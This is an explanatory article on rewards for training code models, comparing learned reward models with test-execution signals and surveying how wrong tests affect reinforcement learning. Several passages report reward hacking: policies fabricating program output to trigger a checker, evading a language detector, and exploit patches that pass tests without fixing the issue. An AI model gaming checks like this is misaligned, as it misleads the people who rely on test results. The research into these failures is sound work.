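# Learned Reward Models and Execution Signals as Rewards for Post-Training Code Models

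## What are the two kinds of reward, and how does training use them?

Language models that write code learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text and source code. All later training is called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sorts post-training into three methods: imitating example answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

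In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, the output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This doesn't require a reference answer for the model to copy. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete output sampled from it a rollout. For a code model, a rollout is a program, often preceded by long reasoning. Sampling is random, so one prompt can yield many different rollouts.

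*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) calls the score an extrinsic reward, meaning it comes from outside the policy. For code, it has two main sources. An execution signal comes from running the program, usually against tests. A reward model is a second neural network, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, that scores a program without running it. When a test runner or another checking program supplies the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

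### One task, scored both ways

In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. Three tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. A program usually gets a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

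Here are four programs that a policy might write. The test results are real; the reward-model scores are invented for illustration.

| Program | Tests passed | Test reward | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop that keeps the last two numbers and adds them | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Plain recursion, fib(n−1) + fib(n−2), returning n when n is below 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The same recursion, but returning 1 when n is below 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
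| A single line returning n(n+1)/2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | −1.8 |

The first two programs are both correct and get the same reward from these tests, even though the loop computes fib(50) in fifty steps and the recursion needs about 40 billion function calls. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) made the same point with its own pair of Fibonacci programs and suggested, as a hypothetical, that a learned critic might come to tell such programs apart.

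The third program differs from the second by one character and returns 89 for fib(10), so it fails the tests. A reward model scores the program from its text alone, and that text is nearly identical to a correct program's, so the score could easily be high.

The last program computes the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. These sums happen to equal the Fibonacci numbers at n = 0, 1 and 10, the only inputs tested. At n = 2, the program returns 3 instead of 1. This is a false positive, a wrong program that receives the reward for a correct one. A programmer would reject it at a glance, and a decent reward model probably would too. A test at one more input would also have caught the error.

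### How preference pairs become scores

A reward model learns its scores from preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one is better. The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, apply it to code as follows. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two programs for one task, then the probability that A is the better one is

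P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The loop and the recursion in the table differ by 0.7, which gives the loop a 67% chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

A pair ranked in the right order with a score gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong order has a loss of 2.13, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

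The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no threshold above which code works. Unlike a test reward of 1, which always means that the program passed, a reward-model score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

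### From scores to updates

Many recent systems turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. That network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops it and compares rollouts with each other:

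1. Sample a group of G rollouts for the same prompt.
2. Score each one, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute an advantage for each rollout: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Raise the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

A clipping rule limits the last step. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the intended direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further on that batch.

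These steps are the same whatever the source of the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, with 64 rollouts per question, although GRPO has since become a standard tool for RLVR. According to the paper, comparing answers within a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the group mean also removes the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry score.

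### Four rollouts

If one program in a group of four passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses G, the group size, as the divisor in the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing program then gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. Implementations that use G − 1 instead get +1.5 and −0.5. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would not change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

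Now suppose all four fail. All four rewards are 0, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from this prompt, and the computing time spent on the four rollouts is wasted. The same problem occurs when every rollout in a group passes.

How often this happens depends on the policy's chance p of solving the prompt. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of size G contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At p = 5%, a group of four is mixed 19% of the time and a group of 64 is mixed 96% of the time. At p = 1%, the figures fall to 4% and 47%. Larger groups help but require more compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, warns that the range of useful prompts narrows as the policy improves, and recommends logging the share of unanimous groups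 from the first step.

The losses can be large. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of one set of hard reasoning problems, even with 16 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct rollout and found that it had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test performance across checkpoints. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since a weaker policy also leaves more problems with no correct rollout.

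A reward model can break the tie between the four failing programs. If it scores them 2, 1, 0 and 1, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Training then pushes the policy towards the first program and away from the third. This is useful if the first program is one small mistake away from a solution. But the advantages would look the same if that program merely resembled the good programs in the reward model's training data, and the policy would then learn to write a wrong program more often.

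The advantages also stay the same if all the score differences shrink by the same factor. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. So a reward model that barely separates four bad programs changes the policy as much as one that separates them clearly. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, skip the division by the standard deviation, so small score differences produce small advantages.

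Lambert gives a different reason for skipping the division, one that matters for test rewards. The division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts get the same result. A lone success among 64 rollouts receives an advantage of +7.9, while each success receives +1 when half the group succeeds. The larger advantage may be useful on a hard problem, where successes are rare, but if the lone success is a false positive, training strongly reinforces a wrong solution.

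### Sparse and dense rewards

Researchers call a pass-or-fail reward sparse and a reward model's score dense, but they use "dense" in two senses. Zhu and colleagues mean that the score is graded, so two failing programs can receive different numbers. Others mean that feedback arrives at many points within one rollout. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system for training code models on test results, used both graded rewards and feedback within a rollout. The reward was −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. A smaller network, the critic, learned to predict which of these outcomes a program would get, and its token-by-token estimates determined how much each token counted in the update.

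Execution can therefore supply a graded reward without any reward model. If the four failing programs had passed 60%, 30%, 0% and 30% of their tests, partial credit would have produced the same +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. There are also other ways to handle an all-wrong group. Some training methods discard unanimous groups and sample other prompts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the policy part of a reference solution to start from, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* supplies hints. The need for a signal on hard prompts is a good reason to use reward models, but it is also a reason to use partial credit or these other methods.

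### The KL penalty

A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift a long way from the model it started as, and lose abilities on the way. The common restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's probability. It is zero when the two models agree. With β at 0.1, say, a program that has become ten times more likely than it was under the reference loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, from its reward. The policy can still move, but it needs a reason.

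Developers apply the penalty in different places. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. *DeepSeekMath* keeps the advantage calculation simple by adding the penalty directly to the training loss, with β set to 0.04.

*DeepSeekMath* presents the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model, which happens when further training raises the score but lowers true quality. A test suite is also a proxy for quality, and Gehring and colleagues kept the penalty when they trained on test results. Other recent work with rule-based checkers, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it, which makes sense if one trusts the checker, because there is then less to guard against.

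### Training against best-of-N

Either kind of reward can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy generates N answers, the reward ranks them, and the user gets the top one.

Reward models have a practical advantage in ranking candidate solutions, because a new request from a user rarely comes with a full test suite. Ranking by execution therefore requires generating tests and running every candidate, while a reward model needs one pass through the network per candidate. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, with eight candidates per problem. CURE, a method based on generated unit tests, scored 43.63, against 37.7 for Skywork, a general-purpose reward model. Their own code-specific model, CodeScaler, performed about as well as the unit-test methods with a tenth of the delay.

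A reward that succeeds at best-of-N may still fail in training. With N = 8, a bad reward can at most select the worst of eight programs sampled from an unchanged policy. Training applies the reward repeatedly, and each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Gehring and colleagues made 12,000 updates to their smaller model, and a small but consistent error in the reward can accumulate over a run of that length. The policy's programs also change during training and may end up unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

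### How chat and code went different ways

General chat training came to rely on reward models because no program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT in 2022, for which OpenAI fine-tuned a model on example answers, trained a reward model on human comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods. For code, researchers could use tests. Le and colleagues did so in 2022, using the learned critic to supplement the test results rather than replace them. In 2024, Gehring and colleagues let the policy make up to three attempts at a problem, showing it the error messages in between, and based the final reward on tests alone: +1 if every test passed and −1 if any failed. Llama 3.1 70B's solve rate on the CodeContests test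 set rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. Lambert and others introduced the term RLVR that autumn with a model called Tülu 3, and DeepSeek R1 then made the method famous. The two kinds of reward were never fully separated, and R1's last training stage used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

### The dispute

Paul and colleagues think code training has been too narrow, mainly because tests need code that runs by itself, and most real code depends on other code. They say this excludes most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. Somebody also has to supply the tests, and those that language models write are often brittle or wrong. Even a good correctness suite normally doesn't measure memory use, readability or security, which a reward model can at least try to score. Zhu and colleagues focus more on finer scores,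 and say the graded reward gives the policy more to learn from.

Paul and colleagues say reward models also have an "implicit regularizing effect" when the goal is noisy or underspecified. Regularisation means keeping a model from fitting errors and accidental patterns in its reward. They give this as a reason why general chat training uses reward models, but the effect may not carry over to code.

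The argument for execution is that a test result records what a program did, while a reward model guesses from the program's text, and a single character can make that guess wrong. Gehring and colleagues argue that models have to ground their output in feedback from the real environment, and they keep a private set of tests so that a policy cannot earn reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages. Lambert observes that most setups with unit tests don't use a reward model, because over-optimisation is not much of a problem in such domains. Zhu and colleagues, who favour reward models, concede that earlier attempts to train code models on them struggled to match execution and often ran into instability and reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task.

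The two positions are closer than they are often made to sound. Paul and colleagues describe reward models as a complement to execution, and Zhu and colleagues label their preference pairs by running tests. Hardly anyone disputes that good tests, where they exist, measure correctness better than a reward model does, or that execution can't provide a reward when no test can run. The harder cases are those where the tests are too few or faulty, like the three assertions that accept n(n+1)/2 as a Fibonacci function. In those cases, how strongly grounding favours execution depends on how often real test suites accept wrong code like this.

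## How often are test results wrong, and how much does that harm training?

Most false positives occur when code mishandles a case that no test covers, such as an empty list or a negative number. This is how the n(n+1)/2 program passed as a Fibonacci function.

False negatives usually come from tests that check for things the task description doesn't require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in a real Python project. In one, the model must make pylint, a code-checking tool, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation from the original programmer's fix. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails when the tests try to import the function. The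 other task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

### Wrong programs that pass

The simplest way to find false positives is to write more tests and see which programs stop passing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, fell by as much as 29% with 80 times as many tests.

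Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did something similar with MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems with about three tests each. Of the programs that passed those tests, 15.3% failed a larger set averaging 105 tests per problem. But when Zhang later examined all 2,821 such cases from one set of training runs, he confirmed a real bug in only 48% of them. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, either using inputs that the problem rules out or rejecting correct code.

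Repository tasks are harder to audit because a fix can take many valid forms. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model try to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and part of the original fix. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the original fix on extra inputs. One exploit set its security variables only for the file names in the test.

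With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted at least one exploit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and other papers still cite numbers from that version. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the tasks had accepted only copies of the original fix.

Even the corrected rates overstate the attacker's success. A patch can differ from the original fix and still be a reasonable solution. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. A policy in training also doesn't have access to the original fix, and when Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped from 57.8% to 32.0%.

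The share of rewarded programs that are wrong matters more for training than the share of tasks whose tests accept some wrong program. A task's tests may accept one contrived patch and still reject nearly every wrong patch that a policy would write. Rajan therefore also checked public collections of training examples that their developers had kept because the tests passed. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 patches from SWE-smith to be wrong, 5.4% of 485 from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these patches, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed. The SWE-smith figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either of two reviewers called wrong.

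### Correct programs that fail

Evidence of false negatives comes from OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description doesn't mention.

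OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

OpenAI responded by recommending a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. The estimate includes tasks with tests that reject correct code, tests that accept incorrect code, or misleading descriptions. The benchmark's developers later spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to exploit 100 tasks from the repaired version and succeeded on 23.

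### Tests that language models write

Repairing tests by hand on this scale takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly ask language models to write them. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that produced a pass or fail result failed on the original fix, so using them as rewards would have penalized correct code. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and at least one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

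Each of these tests had to separate a correct fix from a patch designed to look like it, which is unusually difficult. Tests for an ordinary new problem may do better. A simple safeguard is to run every new test on a known correct solution and discard any that reject it. This removes the obvious false negatives but doesn't catch tests that are too weak. A language model certified some of the tests that survived this check as blocking an exploit. Rajan could verify 42 of those certifications by running the test, and 16 of the 42 tests let the exploit through.

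### From error rates to a learning signal

Suppose for now that a test result depends only on whether the program is correct. Let FP be the chance that a wrong program passes and FN the chance that a correct one fails. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, then a correct program's expected reward is 1 − FN and a wrong program's is FP. The difference between them is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN.

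This is the Youden index, which W. J. Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect suite and 0 for a suite that passes correct and wrong programs equally often.

If the tests have a false positive rate (FP) of 0.2 and a false negative rate (FN) of 0.1, a correct program receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one receives 0.2, so the difference, J, is 0.7. If FP is 0.6 and FN is 0.5, a correct program receives 0.5 on average and a wrong one 0.6, so J is −0.1 and training favours wrong code.

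Many of the rewarded programs can be wrong even when J is positive. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, then out of 100 rollouts graded by the first suite, 18 of the 20 correct programs pass, and so do 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Nearly half of the rewarded programs are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction because 90% of the correct programs get the reward and only 20% of the wrong ones do.

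The errors do slow training. The rewards have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so in a large group GRPO gives a correct program an average advantage of about +1.18 and a wrong one about −0.30. With perfect tests, these would be +2.0 and −0.5. The errors therefore shrink the gap between correct and wrong programs to 59% of that size. This is a bigger loss than you would expect from J alone, because the errors also raise the standard deviation.

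### Predicting whole training runs

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation from one update to a whole run. They treat each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. Each option, or arm, is a recurring way of answering the prompt, and it is either correct or wrong. Let p be the total probability that the policy gives to wrong arms. In the simplest version of their model, with many small GRPO steps,

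rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy ends up correct. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1. At exactly zero, the policy only drifts.

In the model, then, errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive. This "rate, not fate" claim has two exceptions within the model itself. A policy that never produces a correct answer has nothing to reinforce, so it doesn't change. If training includes a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower J reduces final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

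Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then flipped some results at random to produce the chosen error rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | FP | FN | Solved after training | Change in points |
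|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The boundary appeared at zero, as the model predicts. The claim about final accuracy is less certain, because every run with errors ended below the clean run, and 1,410 updates are too few to tell whether those runs would have caught up.

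The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the formula implies. Speed should be proportional to the size of J, but the model lost almost all of its ability at J = −0.1 and gained at most 3.2 points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they were heading toward a correct solution. That would lower J further as training continues.

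The two runs at J = 0.3 show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula above explains this better than Rad and colleagues do. At the starting accuracy, J / σ is about 1.6 for the run with only false negatives and about 0.7 for the run with only false positives. Rewards are rare when tests reject most correct programs, and GRPO gives rare rewards extra weight. Groups of only eight lose part of this advantage because many contain no reward at all. Rad and colleagues rely instead on a result about the late stages of training, where the remaining errors shrink as 1/t² if there are no false negatives and as 1/t otherwise. That result favours the run with only false positives, which did worse.

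### Random errors

The errors in these experiments were random and independent of one another. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used random errors and found that they harmed training even less. They trained Qwen3 8B, a larger model, on the 374 MBPP training problems. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly decided whether to invert the test results for its entire group of rollouts, turning every pass into a failure and every failure into a pass.

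The clean runs reached an average validation score of 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of this with up to 20% of groups inverted, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are rough because the validation set has only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training tolerates these inversions because inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so the ranking of programs within the group is either entirely right or exactly backwards. If this happens 20% of the time, the policy gets four updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction. Over many updates, the wrong ones cancel an equal number of right ones, leaving 60% of the original signal on average.

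Errors in individual rollouts scramble the ranking within a group, and they did more harm than errors that invert whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of rollouts individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted whole groups at the same 10% rate and 0.900 with no errors. J was 0.8 in both noisy settings.

Other models may be less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on mathematics problems in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that level and the bandit model predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of those studies, entirely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points on a standard benchmark.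 Researchers still disagree about the cause, but because Qwen models can improve on random rewards, they are a poor guide to how much noise other models can tolerate.

### Errors that repeat

Real test errors are rarely random. Some tests fail unpredictably, for instance because of a timeout, but a fixed suite generally gives the same program the same result. The three Fibonacci assertions, for example, will accept n(n+1)/2 in every rollout that contains it. Such errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the output, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid that property.

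This makes J unreliable as a forecast. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, writes a wrong program that always passes another 10%, and writes wrong programs that always fail the remaining 80%. One wrong program in nine passes, so FP is 11% and J is 0.89, which seems excellent. Training then removes the failing programs, but the reward doesn't favour the correct program over the wrong one that passes, because both earn a reward of 1. Every remaining wrong program now passes, so FP has risen to 100% and J has fallen to 0, even though the test suite hasn't changed.

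In the bandit model, among arms with equal rewards, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually replaces the others. An accepted wrong program would therefore replace the correct one if it was more common at the start.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose by building specific errors into a checker. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

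Random errors mostly delayed learning, as in the other studies. A checker that systematically rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to leave out the mark. Rejecting every answer in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

A policy can't escape in this way if a checker rejects every correct answer to some group of questions, because it then gets no useful signal on those questions and stops improving on them. The pylint task comes close to this, since a fix can pass only if the policy happens to choose the name get_annotation.

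Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word to otherwise ordinary solutions and levelled off at 64.3% correct (Gupta and Joshi). When the required word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

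The two words differ in the behaviour that comes with them. "Certainly" is a harmless way to start a normal solution. To include "python", the policy began writing Python code for the sum and then making up the output, since it had no way to run the code. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern:

C(t) = the average true advantage of outputs that contain pattern t.

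The true advantage comes from an accurate checker. C is positive if outputs with the pattern are correct more often than outputs without it, and negative if they are correct less often. Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative C mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

The overall error rate did not predict which of these would happen. One comparison tested two versions of a checker that accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its J was higher, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. This was probably because it steadily pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

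### What a real suite did

Zhang ran the closest equivalent for code of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, but used errors already present in a widely used test suite rather than designing them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems in two groups of five runs. Rewards came from the original tests in one group, about three per problem, and from the larger set of about 105 per problem in the other. Each run had 400 updates, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.

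Training on the original tests produced 8.37 points more reward than training on the stronger tests, but the resulting models performed almost equally well. On 292 problems outside the training set, graded with larger test sets, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set.

About 15% of rewarded rollouts were false positives. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the stronger tests reject. But the share of false positives did not grow during training, even in a longer run of 800 updates. Zhang also sampled the models before any training and found that they already made mostly the same mistakes. Training on the weak tests seems to have left existing errors uncorrected without adding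 many new ones. The pattern held in two other small models.

The result is only partly reassuring, because training on either suite added just 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems outside the training set, and less on the others, so there was little gain to lose. A loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the total gain. The stronger tests also reject some correct code, so the study compares a suite that is too lenient with one that is sometimes too strict.

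Zhang's and Egashira's results are compatible if the harm from an error depends on how widely a policy can exploit it. Writing "python" earned a reward on every question, so each success reinforced the habit on all of them. A missing edge case in one MBPP problem rewards one kind of mistake on that problem, and the same mistake will usually fail on others. Gupta and Joshi's survey similarly finds that false positives cause plateaus or collapse when a policy can learn to trigger them, while errors it can't trigger behave more like noise. Most of the collapses they surveyed involved either language-model judges or tests that the policy could overwrite, and few involved ordinary gaps in a test suite.

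The "good enough" in Plesner and colleagues' title therefore applies to errors that change from one attempt to the next. They acknowledge that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. Zhang's experiment covers such blind spots, but only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. On Rajan's 49 repository tasks, the stronger attacker found exploits for more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one, against the same tests. A test suite that did no measurable harm to a small model could harm a more capable one, particularly if one shortcut, such as recognising the test's inputs, works on many tasks.

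## How is a reward model for code trained, and where do its labels come from?

A reward model can score code that has no tests, but training one requires many labeled examples of good and bad code. The labels for CodeScaler and for SWE-RM, a reward model for coding agents, come from test results. The labels for Themis-RM, a family of reward models from Paul and colleagues, come more from programmers' edits and from language models.

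### Pairs from a training run

CodeScaler begins with ordinary test-based reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, with GRPO for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 programming problems. Each problem has at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. The policy wrote eight programs per problem, and the tests sorted them into passes and failures. Zhu and colleagues then reused these programs to train a reward model:

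1. Discard the programs from the first 100 steps.
2. Pair a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one test on the same problem, and label the passing program as better. This gave 52,574 pairs.
3. For about 30% of the examples, add a pair whose worse answer is a program written for a different problem.
4. Train on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, going through the data three times.

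Zhu and colleagues used programs generated by a policy during its training instead of sampling from several finished models. The policy improves as it trains, so its programs cover a wide range of quality.

Step 3 keeps the network from learning to ignore the prompt. Both programs in each pair from step 2 attempt the right problem, so a network trained only on those pairs could learn to rank programs by how sound the code looks. A policy could then earn a high score for a tidy sorting function when the prompt asks for Fibonacci numbers.

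Zhu and colleagues initialized CodeScaler from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, so it had already learned to compare answers before it was trained on these pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser label that counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. A policy trained with these labels averaged 37.94 across four benchmarks, compared with 38.56 for strict labels. They conclude that partly correct programs add noise. But MBPP, the beginner-level benchmark, accounts for the whole difference. The policy trained with looser labels scored 4.8 points lower there, but 1.1 and 1.8 points higher on two sets of contest problems. In best-of-8 selection, strict labels did better on all four benchmarks, but always by less than a point, so the evidence for them is fairly weak.

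Bradley–Terry scores have no minimum, so a program with broken syntax could outscore a working one. When Zhu and colleagues use CodeScaler as a training reward, they therefore give 0 to any answer that doesn't contain a single block of code that parses. Every other answer gets ln(1 + e^z), where z is its raw score. This is always above zero. For example, a raw score of 3 becomes 3.05, and −3 becomes 0.05.

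### Whole agent sessions

A coding agent tries to fix an issue by searching files, running commands and editing code over many turns. The record of this session is called a trajectory. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) trained a reward model to read a whole trajectory and the final patch, then predict whether the agent fixed the issue.

Two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks from four public collections, which produced more than 400,000 trajectories of up to 100 turns. About 100,000 were usable. The labels came from tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix.

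Shum and colleagues also dropped every task that no trajectory solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This would remove a task like the pylint one if no agent guessed the function name. It also removes tasks that were too hard, and it doesn't filter out tests that accept wrong patches. Some false positives probably remain, since one of the four collections is SWE-smith, which Rajan's audit covered.

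SWE-RM is a language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Its prompt ends by asking whether the assistant resolved the request, and training teaches it to answer YES or NO. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If P(YES) is 0.6 and P(NO) is 0.2, the score is 0.75. This method needs no pairs because each label describes a single trajectory. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score can also be interpreted on its own. If the model is well calibrated, about 75% of trajectories that score 0.75 succeed.

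To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sort trajectories into ten bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of trajectories in each bin. They added this measure after two early reward models with nearly equal best-of-N results behaved very differently as training rewards.

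Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse at best-of-N as N grew, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad trajectory to get a mistakenly high score. Best-of-N results improved up to about 25,000 examples and changed little after that.

Shum and colleagues then held the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed trajectories. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for trajectories from Qwen3-Coder Flash and Max.

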